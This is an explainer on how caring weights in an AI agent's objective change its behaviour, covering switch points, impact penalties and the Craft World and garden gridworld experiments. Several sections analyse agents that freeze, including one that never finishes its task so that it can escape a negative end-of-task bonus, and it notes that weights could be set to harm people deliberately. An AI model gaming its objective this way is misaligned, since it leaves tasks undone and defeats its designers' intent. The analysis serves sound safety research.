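# How an AI agent's behaviour changes as it is made to care more about others

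## What a caring weight is and why behaviour changes in steps

A caring weight is a number in an AI agent's objective that sets how much the welfare of others counts relative to its own task. At zero, only the task counts. As the number rises, the agent typically stops harming those around it, then takes extra steps to help them, and at high values may give up much of its own task or do nothing. "Caring" describes the formula and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. The number appears in papers as alpha, beta or lambda.

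AI safety researchers study such weights because the task a designer specifies usually leaves out most of what the designer wants the agent to leave alone. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only goal is to buy coffee kills the people in the coffee shop who stand in its way. Nothing in the robot's objective counts against killing them, whereas a weight on other people's welfare would. Someone has to choose that weight, however, and behaviour does not change smoothly with it. An agent can act the same way over a wide range of weights and then change course at a single value.

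### Agents, policies and returns

Much of the work on caring weights uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition. Many test environments are gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. A state in a gridworld might record where the agent is, what it carries and whether a vase is unbroken.

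A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the agent may never enter. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random with set probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects under a policy. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Because the return depends partly on chance, researchers compare policies by expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

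The task return is the total reward for the agent's own task, before anything is added for others. A bystander is a person or another agent whom the acting agent affects but does not work for.

### Welfare bonus and impact penalty

Designers bring bystanders into the objective in two main ways. A welfare bonus adds their welfare to the task return:

score = T + c × W

Here T is the task return, W is the return that others receive and c is the caring weight. W can rise as well as fall, so the agent's score improves when it helps others and not only when it avoids harming them. An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world, whoever feels the change:

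score = T − c × D

D measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state, which researchers call the baseline state.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues study an agent that does its task alone before others use the environment. On its last step, the agent receives a bonus equal to the return that later users can expect from the state it leaves behind, averaged over a set of guesses about who they are and what they want. One "caring coefficient" multiplies the agent's own reward and another multiplies the bonus. Only the ratio of the two affects which policy is best, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. The caring weight is therefore the coefficient on others divided by the coefficient on self. A cautious variant in the same paper counts a bystander's prospects only up to their starting level, so it penalises harm but doesn't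 reward improvement.

For the penalty, the usual reference is Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At every step their agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the deviation from the baseline state. They compare three baselines:

- the starting state, which is the world as the agent found it;
- inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start;
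- stepwise inaction, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

"Doing nothing" has an exact meaning here. The no-op is an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

A penalty requires no knowledge of what anyone wants. This is its main attraction, but it also means the penalty can miss what matters. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each unit of waste by mass. A reaction that produces a little toxic waste then scores better than one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty's weight does not correct this choice, and at a high enough weight the plant stops.

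### Where one plan overtakes another

Suppose plan A does better at the task and plan B is better for others. Under a welfare bonus A scores T(A) + c × W(A), and B scores T(B) + c × W(B). Setting the two equal and solving for c gives the weight at which B draws level:

c = (T(A) − T(B)) / (W(B) − W(A))

This fraction is the switch point. The top is what the agent loses by making the change and the bottom is what others gain, so a favour becomes worthwhile at a low weight when the agent loses little and others gain a lot.

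Suppose a delivery robot's shortest path runs through a space where someone is working. The robot has three plans: ignore the person and drive through, take a detour, or take a longer route and carry supplies the person needs. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Plan | Task return | Others' welfare | Total | Best when the caring weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10 | −8 | 2 | below 1/8 |
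| Detour | 9 | 0 | 9 | between 1/8 and 4 |
| Carry supplies | 5 | 1 | 6 | above 4 |

The robot loses 1 by taking the detour and spares the person a loss of 8, so the detour overtakes driving through at a weight of 1/8. With carrying supplies, the robot loses another 4 and the person gains 1, so that plan overtakes the detour at a weight of 4. Driving through and carrying supplies also cross, at 5/9, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change there because both plans score about 5.6 and the detour scores 9. The robot changes plans only at crossings where the two tied plans have the highest score.

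On a graph of score against caring weight, each plan is a straight line that starts at the plan's task return and has a slope equal to the others' welfare. The agent follows whichever line is highest, so its score forms a chain of straight segments that bends upwards at each switch point. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives this picture for any objective that is a weighted sum. The plan stays the same along each segment, even though the score may change. A world with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so it has finitely many switch points.

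Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, plot every policy as a point, with one coordinate for each objective. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy can improve on in one objective without doing worse in another. They prove that the front consists of flat pieces (straight segments, when there are two objectives), that its corners are deterministic policies, and that for any choice of weights, some corner is optimal. A step from one corner to a neighbouring one changes the agent's action in exactly one state. Their proof covers agents that minimise a long-run average cost. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, give the matching result for discounted rewards, which holds for almost all rewards and transition probabilities.

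Changing the action in one state can turn a detour into a supply run, because a policy already contains actions for states the agent has not yet reached, such as standing in the corridor with a box of supplies. Once the action at the fork changes, the agent enters those states and follows a different course from there. A tiny increase in the weight can therefore visibly change the agent's behaviour. With continuous actions, such as how hard to brake, there may be a plan between any two others, and behaviour can then shift gradually.

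### What rises and what falls with the weight

In the robot example the person never does worse as the weight goes up and the robot's task return never improves. This holds in general, and the proof is short. Let A be a best plan at some weight c and B a best plan at a higher weight d. Then:

T(A) + c × W(A) ≥ T(B) + c × W(B)

T(B) + d × W(B) ≥ T(A) + d × W(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (d − c) × (W(B) − W(A)) ≥ 0. Since d is larger than c, W(B) is at least W(A), so others do at least as well at the higher weight. Substituting this into the first line shows that T(A) is at least T(B).

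The sum of the two returns is highest at a weight of 1 if the agent optimises perfectly, because its objective there, T + W, is that sum. When the agent switches behaviour at a weight below 1, it loses less than others gain and the total rises, whereas at a switch above 1 it loses more than they gain and the total falls. In the example, the total rises from 2 to 9 at a weight of 1/8 and drops to 6 at a weight of 4, so every weight between those two gives the same total as a weight of 1. The region above 1 is that of self-sacrifice, where the agent gives up a large part of its own return for a smaller gain to others, as when the robot with the supplies gives up 4 so that someone else can gain 1.

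Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues observed this pattern in trained agents across the versions of the bonus they tried. As the coefficient rose, the acting agent's reward stayed level or fell, the others' reward stayed level or rose, and the sum peaked at a middle value. They also worked out the exact switch points of one small experiment by hand. An agent that has not finished learning can break the pattern, since the proof assumes the agent finds the best plan at each weight. A sweep is an experiment that repeats training or planning at many values of one weight. A dip in others' welfare partway through a sweep is therefore a sign that training is incomplete or that the objective's W differs from the welfare the experimenter measured.

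### Plans that no weight selects

Suppose the robot has a fourth plan, picking up a few supplies on its way, with a task return of 7 and a welfare of 0.4. None of the other three plans beats it on both counts, yet no caring weight makes it the best choice. It has 2 less task return than the detour and 0.4 more welfare, so it needs a weight of at least 5 to match the detour's score. But at any weight above 10/3, carrying the full load scores higher than it does. It comes closest to being chosen at a weight of 4, where it scores 8.6 and both the detour and the full load score 9. The robot would choose this plan at some weight only if its welfare were more than 0.5.

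A designer who wants this compromise cannot get it by adjusting the weight. The 2014 survey has a similar example about mining. One site holds only one mineral, another holds only a second, and a third holds both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the mixed site, for instance to please two groups of clients, even though no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable.

The result changes if the robot can choose between plans at random. If it takes the detour 60 per cent of the time and carries supplies the other 40 per cent, it averages a task return of 7.4 and a welfare of 0.4, which beats the fourth plan on one measure and equals it on the other. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states the general rule that randomly mixing plans that are each selected by some weight is enough to build the whole Pareto front. *Robust Markov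 Decision Processes* (2026) states that once an agent may randomise, every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some positive weights. The fourth plan is consistent with this because it is no longer Pareto optimal once mixtures are available.

However, the mixture is better only on average, since on any given day the person in the workspace receives either a full load or nothing. The *Practical Guide* itself remarks that patients would probably object if their doctor picked medicines at random. Choosing a weight is also not enough to make the robot mix the two options. At a weight of exactly 4, the robot is indifferent between the detour, the supply run and every mixture of them. It strictly prefers the detour just below 4 and the supply run above 4.

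### When doing nothing scores best

Impact penalties also have switch points, and past one of them the agent does nothing. An agent that only takes the no-op earns no task reward and, in the simplest case, has no impact, so it scores 0. A plan with task reward T and impact D scores T − c × D, which is below 0 once the weight c exceeds T/D. When c is higher than the largest such ratio of any available plan, the agent does best by doing nothing. This is called freezing, where the agent fails to do the task because inaction or endless delay scores better than any way of finishing it. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, likewise says that an agent does nothing when the weight is too high and may cause unintended high impact when it is too low.

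The useful weights lie between the two. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate them with a vase and an omelette. An agent can save a little time by walking through a vase, and it can make an omelette only by breaking eggs. The weight should be high enough that the agent walks around the vase and low enough that it still breaks the eggs. Suppose the path through the vase has a reward of 10 and an impact of 5, and the path around it has a reward of 9 and an impact of 1. The agent starts to walk around at a weight of 1/4, which is the 1 of reward it gives up divided by the 4 of impact it avoids, and it freezes at a weight of 9, which leaves a wide range of useful weights.

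The range of weights that produce the careful path can also be empty. If the careful path earns only 6 and has an impact of 4, it yields 1.5 units of reward per unit of impact, while the path through the vase yields 2. Below a weight of 2 the agent breaks the vase, and above 2 it stands still. The careful path is not the best option at any weight, for the same geometric reason that the robot's fourth plan never was, with the no-op now one of the neighbours. Designers often start with a high penalty and lower it until the agent acts, and Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

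They also say that for a given cap on impact, some penalty weight leads an agent to the same solution as the cap would. In the example just given, this fails if the agent has to commit to one path, because no penalty weight selects the careful path, as a cap of 4 does.

The freezing ratio assumes that doing nothing (the no-op) has no impact. This is true when the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing. But if the baseline is the starting state and the world changes by itself, the agent is penalised even for doing nothing. Doing nothing can also reduce the task reward, for example when the agent loses a point for every step. In that case, the ratio uses the plan's reward minus the reward for doing nothing, instead of the plan's full reward.

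A welfare bonus can cause a standstill in another way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent the bonus when it finishes, but the bonus is negative if the outlook for others is bad, so the agent can avoid it by never finishing. They prove that this cannot happen when rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. Under those conditions, the step penalties for never finishing add up to more than any finite penalty at the end.

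### Converting between scales

Many papers split a total weight of 1 between the agent and others instead of using a separate weight on others. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) multiplies the agent's own value by a selfishness share between 0 and 1, and the other agent's value by the remainder. Dividing the objective by the share gives a caring weight of (1 − share)/share. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) starts with free weights on the agent's own reward and on others' reward, then requires them to add up to 1, which gives the same scale.

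Work on self-driving cars often uses an angle from social psychology called social value orientation. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) multiplies the car's own reward by the cosine of the angle and the others' reward by the sine, so the caring weight is the tangent. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), where a car meets a pedestrian, the angle runs from 0 degrees (only self) to 90 degrees (only others). *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) limits the angle to 45 degrees, where the car gives equal weight to its own interest and that of the human driver behind it. The caring weight at that limit is 1, so this car never accepts a loss larger than the other driver's gain, provided that the two are measured in comparable units.

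| Point on the scale | Caring weight | Selfishness share | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only self | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| Robot starts to take the detour | 0.125 | 0.89 | 7.1° |
| Equal weight | 1 | 0.5 | 45° |
| Robot starts to carry supplies | 4 | 0.2 | 76° |
| Only others | no finite value | 0 | 90° |

Evenly spaced selfishness shares do not give evenly spaced caring weights. A sweep over shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 tests caring weights of 0, 1/3 and 1. The robot's behaviour switches at a weight of 1/8, between the first two tested, so the sweep cannot show exactly where the switch happens. At a selfishness share of 0, the agent's own return drops out of the objective, so when two plans are equally good for others, the agent may pick the one that is needlessly bad for its own task.

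When there are several bystanders, the weight's effect also depends on whether it multiplies their total or average welfare. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent with an altruism level of 0 ignores others, and one with a level of 1 values their welfare as much as its own. But a group of n agents becomes fully cooperative only at a level of n − 1, which is consistent with the level multiplying the others' average welfare. If so, an agent at level 1 in a group of five gives each of the other four a quarter of the weight it gives itself.

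None of these conversions determines what one unit of reward is worth. If the experimenter records the person's welfare in cents instead of euros, the robot's world stays the same, but every welfare figure grows a hundredfold and the switch points fall to 1/800 and 1/25. With a weight of 1, the robot used to take the detour, but now it makes the supply run. It still maximises the total, but the total now adds euros to cents. Li and colleagues note that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight generally has to convert units of impact into units of reward as well as express how much impact matters.

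There may be no agreed way to convert one person's or agent's gains and losses into another's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for the difference in scale, but that suitable values may be hard to find. For the same reason, weights from different papers cannot be compared directly. A weight of 10 in one environment may require less sacrifice from an agent than a weight of 0.1 in another.

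## Two agents and one key: the Craft World experiments

Craft World is a small gridworld in the style of the video game Minecraft. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used it to test the welfare bonus they propose. Two agents each have to build a box, but there is only one key to the factory, so an agent that leaves with the key ruins the other's task. In one version of the experiment, both agents are on the board at the same time, and in the other, the second agent enters after the first has left.

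### The board and the reward

The board has a door in the upper left corner, another in the lower right, a toolshed, a materials shop and a factory. To make a box, an agent has to collect wood and a hammer, pick up the key and take everything to the factory. It can put the key down in only two places, one near each door. It may also leave the board with the key, which keeps anyone else out of the factory. Each step gives a reward of −1, so an agent that needs 24 steps has a return of −24.

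Only the acting agent learns to take the other into account. The bystander follows a fixed policy and counts as part of the environment. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose this set-up because an AI system in the real world often cannot make the people around it cooperate.

When both agents are on the board at once, the acting agent's reward at every step is

reward = α₁ × r₁ + α₂ × r₂

where r₁ is its own reward for the step, r₂ is the bystander's, and α₁ and α₂ are the two caring coefficients. When the bystander comes later, it has not earned anything yet, so the formula uses a forecast:

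reward on every step except the last = α₁ × r₁

reward on the last step = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F

Here γ is the discount factor, and F is the average return that later users can expect from the state in which the acting agent leaves the board. Each guess about a later user is a value function, which gives the return that user would collect starting from any given state. In Craft World the acting agent knows exactly which agent comes next and what it will do, so there is only one guess and F is the next agent's return.

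All the experiments set α₁ and γ to 1. The caring weight is therefore α₂, and a late step carries the same penalty as an early one.

### Both agents on the board at once

In this version the two agents start together in the upper left corner, with the key close by. The bystander's fixed policy is to fetch the key if it is available, then the hammer, then the wood. Once it has all three, it makes its box, puts the key down near the lower right door and leaves. If it has the wood and the hammer but the key is gone, it walks to the lower right and waits for the acting agent to return the key.

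Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the acting agent at three caring weights and found three different policies.

| Caring weight | Acting agent's return | Bystander's return | Total | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Uses the key first, then returns it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the bystander use the key first |

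The switch points can be calculated from the returns. Giving the key back lowers the acting agent's return from −24 to −25, a loss of 1, and raises the bystander's from −123 to −33, a gain of 90. The agent therefore starts giving the key back when its weight on the bystander's return reaches 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the bystander go first lowers the agent's return from −25 to −33, a loss of 8, and raises the bystander's from −33 to −25, a gain of 8, so the switch point is 8/8, or 1. Both values match the paper's.

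Leaving with the key and letting the bystander go first also cross, at 9/98, but returning the key scores higher there.

The agent ignores the bystander only within a very narrow range of weights. An experimenter who raised the weight in steps of 0.1 would see the agent keep the key only at 0, and might conclude that any concern at all is enough to change the agent's behaviour. Even with steps of 0.01, the agent would keep the key only at 0 and 0.01.

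The switch point of 1/90, the level of concern at which the agent starts to return the key, also depends on the penalty the experimenters chose for failing to make a box. The bystander's return of −123 includes this penalty of 100, and the other 23 presumably come from its steps. If those 23 stay the same and the penalty is P, returning the key is worth P − 10 to the bystander, and the switch point is 1/(P − 10). With the same board and the same loss to the agent from returning the key, a penalty of 20 would raise the switch point to 1/10, and a penalty of 1,000 would lower it to 1/990.

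The total return is −58 on both sides of the switch point at a weight of 1, because whichever agent uses the key first needs 25 steps and the one that waits needs 33. The agents have the same task and start from the same place, so when the acting agent lets the other go first, they only swap returns. A designer who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer a weight of 0.02 to a weight of 50.

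The choice may still matter to a designer. If the acting agent is a machine and the bystander is a person in a hurry, eight steps of the person's time may well be worth more than eight of the machine's, in which case a weight above 1 is right. At a weight of exactly 1, the two policies tie, and which one a trained agent follows depends on details such as how the learning program breaks ties.

Letting the bystander go first is also not quite self-sacrifice, because the bystander gains as much as the acting agent gives up. The agent could not do a larger favour, because the experimenters had removed the option of carrying extra wood or an extra hammer to limit the number of states, which grows considerably when two agents move at once. The last row of the table therefore holds for every weight above 1.

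The acting agent can safely let the bystander go first only because the bystander's fixed policy always returns the key. If the bystander kept the key, an acting agent that let it go first could never make its own box. The acting agent has learned from experience that the bystander returns the key, and the switch point of 1 holds only for a bystander that does.

### One agent after the other

In the sequential version the acting agent has the board to itself. It makes its box, leaves, and collects the bonus for the state it leaves behind. The bystander then enters by the upper left door to make a box of its own. The acting agent now has more ways to help:

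- It can return the key on its way out.
- It can put the key near the upper left door, where the bystander will come in.
- It can carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory, so that the bystander needs only the key.

The acting agent receives a penalty of 12 for leaving extra wood at the factory, in addition to the penalty for its steps. Each agent must make a box before it can leave the board.

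Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the bystander first and then froze its policy. They trained the acting agent 700 times, with the caring weight going from 0 to 7 in increments of 0.01, and gave it 700,000 training steps at each weight. They ran the whole experiment ten times.

At a weight of 0, the agent leaves with the key. Once the weight is above 0, it returns the key on its way to the exit. It helps more as the weight rises further, until it carries the extra materials to the factory and leaves the key where the bystander enters.

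The rules of the board can explain why any positive weight is enough for the first change. A bystander without a key can never make a box, so it can never leave and loses 1 at every step. Without discounting, that loss is unlimited, and even a tiny share of it outweighs the acting agent's detour of a step or two. The switch point is therefore 0 in theory. A trained agent works with a finite estimate of the loss, which would put the switch point slightly above 0. In the simultaneous version, where the penalty for failure is fixed at 100, the switch point is 1/90.

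### Why the average rises and then falls

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also plot the average of the two agents' returns. It rises steeply when the agent starts returning the key, stays high over a middle range of weights, and drops when the agent starts carrying the extra materials. They write that "too much caring does not yield maximal reward for the collective".

As with any welfare bonus, the average must be highest at a weight of 1. In Craft World, the agent makes larger sacrifices to help the other agent when the weight rises above 1, a result that could only be established by experiment.

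Suppose, for illustration, that carrying the materials leaves the acting agent worse off by 12 in all and saves the bystander 4 steps. The agent starts carrying them when the weight reaches 12/4 = 3. The two agents' total then falls by 8 and their average by 4, because the bystander gains less than the acting agent loses.

The sweep limits how many steps the bystander could actually have saved. The agent carried the materials at some weight no higher than 7, and lost at least 12 steps by doing so. The bystander must therefore have gained at least 12/7 steps, or two in whole steps. It also gained less than the acting agent lost, because the average fell.

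At high weights, the acting agent fetches the wood for the bystander, although Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the bystander could have done this itself with the same or less effort. Returning the key, by contrast, does something for the bystander that it cannot do for itself.

The fall in the average depends on the charge of 12, however. An agent that is going to the factory anyway might bring a second piece of wood with only a few extra steps. Without the charge, this could be worth doing at a weight below 1, and the average would then rise. The experiment shows that an agent with a high enough weight will help even when it loses more than the other agent gains. Whether such cases arise in a real workplace depends on how much the helper loses by helping there.

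Saying that an agent cares "too much" also assumes that a step is equally bad for both agents. A designer who builds a robot to serve people may not mind if it uses 12 units of its own effort to save a person four. For that designer, the average of the two returns is the wrong measure, and a fall in that average is no reason to lower the weight.

### An agent that never leaves

Because the agent receives the bonus only at the end, it has an incentive never to finish, and this incentive grows as the caring weight rises. In Craft World the bonus is always negative, because even a bystander who finds everything in place has to use some steps on its box. With discounting, the negative bonus counts for less the longer the agent stays on the board.

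A made-up example, which does not come from the papers, shows how this works. The discount factor is 0.9 and each step costs the agent 1. The agent has finished its work and could leave in one step. The next agent will have a return of −25 from the state it finds, whether the acting agent leaves now or later. With a caring weight of c, the two extreme choices score as follows:

leave now = −1 − 0.9 × 25 × c = −1 − 22.5c

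never leave = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10

The scores are equal when 22.5c = 9, which gives a weight of c = 0.4. The agent leaves at once if the weight is below 0.4, and does best by staying forever if it is above 0.4.

Leaving after some finite delay is never the single best choice. An agent that leaves on its nth step scores

−10 + 0.9ⁿ × (10 − 25c)

When the weight is below 0.4, the bracket is positive and the score is highest for the smallest n. Above 0.4, the bracket is negative and each extra step of delay improves the score. The agent therefore switches directly from leaving immediately to never leaving as the weight passes 0.4.

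This is freezing, caused here by concern for the next agent. It doesn't help the next agent, which never gets to start. The formula counts the next agent's return only after the acting agent has left, so the score doesn't include the harm of keeping the next agent waiting.

In general, the agent stops leaving when the weight exceeds the cost of a step divided by (1 − γ) times the size of the next agent's loss. With a step cost of 1 and a loss of 25, this gives:

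| Discount factor | Weight above which the agent never leaves |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 40 |
| 1 | None |

Many reinforcement learning programs use discount factors between 0.9 and 0.999, and a designer may choose one for reasons unrelated to bystanders. In this example, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the range of usable weights to a tenth of its size.

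The last row of the table is a case of Proposition 1 in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the result that an optimal agent always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from every state. A policy that might never finish has an expected return of minus infinity, because the agent might receive negative rewards for ever, and with finitely many states and actions those rewards cannot shrink towards zero. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected return, so it scores higher.

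The Craft World experiments have no discounting and a penalty of 1 per step, so the agents leave the board even at a weight of 7.

The proof fails if the agent can stand still without a penalty. It can then score 0 from that point on by never leaving, which is better than any negative charge, even without discounting. The proof also requires α₁ to be above zero, although the proposition does not list this as a condition. At α₁ = 0, the agent's own reward doesn't count, so its steps carry no penalty in the modified reward and it can again avoid a negative charge by staying. A fully selfless agent could therefore stay forever on a board that an agent giving some weight to its own reward would finish.

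A designer could reduce the problem by changing the zero point of the bonus. In the example, the bonus penalises the agent for all 25 steps of the next agent's ordinary work, though it has done that agent no harm. If the bonus counted only the difference from what the next agent could have expected at the start, the penalty for leaving an undamaged board would be 0, so leaving would score −1 and staying −10 at every caring weight. The cautious variant of the bonus, which does not reward improvements, leaves out this subtraction. It uses the lower of the values at the start and the end, so an unharmed bystander still counts as −25 and the agent has the same reason to stay. Even with the subtraction, an agent that has already left the next one 25 steps worse off than at the start would still put off the penalty.

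Another solution is to give the agent part of the bonus at every step. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for keeping its own future tasks achievable. The agent receives the full value of those tasks at the end and a fraction 1 − γ of it at every earlier step. They interpret that fraction as the probability that the current task ends at that step and a new one begins. Their formula is a special case of the one in Craft World only without discounting, when the fraction is zero. In the example, their rule subtracts 2.5c at every step the agent stays. Leaving now scores −1 − 25c and never leaving scores −10 − 25c, so leaving is better by 9 at every weight. In their paper, future tasks have rewards of 0 or 1, so the term is never negative and the agent has no penalty to escape.

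*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to the same end-of-task bonus. It still lists the incentive to avoid finishing as a complication and cites Proposition 1 as the answer.

### What the acting agent has to know and learn

The agents in Craft World learn by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step. On this board the estimates fit in a table. The board is also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, so each new estimate can replace the old one. The sweep of 700 weights took about two and a half hours on one computer. Most real tasks have far too many states for a table, so a larger system has to approximate the values, and an error of a few steps could hide a favour that lowers the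 agent's own return by 1.

The acting agent also starts with the bystander's exact value function, which nobody would have for a real person. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong value functions may do additional harm while trying to help.

A separate test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues shows that the caring weight can fail to help others when an agent is wrong about what they need. In a simulated kitchen, cooking leaves traces of peanut behind. Cleaning them up takes one step and is enough for most users, but an agent with an allergy can cook only if the kitchen has been disinfected, which takes two steps. At a caring weight of 1, an agent with the correct value function disinfects the kitchen. Another agent with the same weight assumes that the next user has the same abilities and needs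 as itself, so it only cleans, and the agent with the allergy cannot cook. A higher weight would not help, because this agent estimates that a clean kitchen is as good as a disinfected one.

The order of events is also artificial, because one agent finishes everything before the next begins. The experimenters call this a simplification, but suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out comes close to this arrangement.

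Finally, the bystander does not adapt, so it never learns to hurry for the key, keep it, or rely on the acting agent's help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a similar gridworld in which every agent learns. Two agents each have a locked door, and one key opens both. An agent receives 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 if both doors are open. Dropping the key after use never lowers an agent's reward and can raise it, so the reward favours sharing even without a caring weight. However, an agent sees only the nine squares around it and cannot tell whether the other agent dropped the key it finds.

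After 10,000 episodes of training each, agents using any of nine learning algorithms opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some continued to open their own doors and kept the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When agents also received a record of their own latest action, those trained with a simple policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward, began to share the key, though results varied widely between runs. Agents trained with the more specialised multi-agent methods still failed.

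These agents had a harder problem than the agents in Craft World because they saw less of the board and each had to learn while the other was changing. A switch point is the weight at which sharing becomes the best policy, but an agent in training may still fail to find that policy.

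## A garden, a mail room and a doll: caring about several people at once

With one bystander, the designer uses a single number to set how much an agent gives up for that person. With several, the designer also has to divide the agent's concern among them, and helping one may inconvenience another. Besides Craft World, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran four smaller gridworld experiments. In the garden, mail room and doll experiments, several other agents may use the board after the acting agent. The kitchen experiment tests what happens when the acting agent misjudges what the next user can do.

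Every step costs 1 in all four, and the weight on the agent's own return is always 1. In the garden, each bystander also has a separate weight:

score = T + c₂ × W₂ + c₃ × W₃

W₂ and W₃ are the returns of agents 2 and 3, and c₂ and c₃ are the weights on them.

### The garden

Three agents want to walk from the bottom left corner to an exit. They go one at a time, starting with the acting agent. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives agent 3 a weight of 1, and the experimenters varied only the weight it gives agent 2.

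| Weight on the owner | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Walks round it |
| 10 | Pays 50 to build a fence, which also keeps agent 3 out |

Three weights are too few to locate the switch points, but we can estimate one from the rewards. If the way round is two steps longer, the acting agent loses 2 by taking it and spares the owner a loss of 20, so it should start walking round at a weight of about 2/20, or 0.1.

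Walking round the garden doesn't stop agent 3, whose fixed policy still takes it through, but the fence does. With the fence, the acting agent loses 50, agent 3 walks two extra steps, and the owner avoids losing another 20. The estimated switch point is therefore (50 + 2)/20 = 2.6, or somewhat above 2.5 for any short detour. This assumes that the owner loses 20 per crossing, not per square, and that the fence is not in the owner's way. If the owner also had to walk two extra steps, the switch point would be 52/18, or about 2.9.

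At either figure the fence is self-sacrifice, since the agent gives up 50 to save the owner 20. But if three agents were due to cross after the first, the fence would save the owner 60 and everyone else would lose 56 in total, so an agent with a weight of 1 on each of them would build it.

### What a high weight on one person does to the rest

Agent 3 has to walk further even though nobody lowered the weight on it. When the weight on the owner is 10, the fence adds 200 to the acting agent's score, less 50 for building it and 2 for agent 3's two-step detour. The detour would outweigh the 150 left after building only if the weight on agent 3 exceeded 75.

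The earlier proof about rising weights covers this case if we group all the returns except the owner's into a single term. As the weight on the owner rises, the owner's return never falls and the weighted sum of the other returns never rises. Any individual return in that sum can still go up or down. Agent 3 loses in the fence example, but it could gain in a world where its interests coincide with the owner's.

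The waste is the 50 it takes to put up the fence, not the detour. Without the fence, the owner would have lost 20 just to save Agent 3 two steps. An agent that weighted everyone equally would therefore put the fence up if it were free.

Control theory has a harsher version of the problem. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies incentives that steer self-interested agents towards a state with higher welfare. When the weights on the agents are nearly equal, that state leaves a surplus that can make everyone better off, but when they are very unequal, the surplus can vanish and every agent, even the favoured one, gets only what it had before. The paper calls this the "agent priority paradox". The proof does not rule it out, because an agent's weight in this model does not directly multiply what the agent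 finally receives, which depends on how the incentives divide the surplus.

Whether a weight of 10 is excessive also depends on the units. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that serves several people, points out that a designer can include each person's weight in their rewards. A weight of 10 on an owner who loses 20 then gives the same objective as a weight of 1 on an owner who loses 200, for whom the fence is clearly worthwhile. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the fence alone whether the designer favours the owner or believes that the owner suffers more.

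Separate weights can also be negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set a weight to make the agent deliberately leave a person worse off, and that the technique can make unfair treatment as systematic as fair treatment.

### The mail room

In the mail room, the agent considers only whether others can do a task, not how well they do it. It picks up a key, collects a package and leaves the key in one of three places. Any of five other agents, A to E, may need the key next, and the acting agent treats them as equally likely to come. Some cannot enter every room. The acting agent's bonus at the end is the caring weight times the share of the five who can reach the key.

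| Caring weight | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can reach it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the closest place | C and D | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D | 80% |
| 25 | The Common Area, far away | Everyone | 100% |

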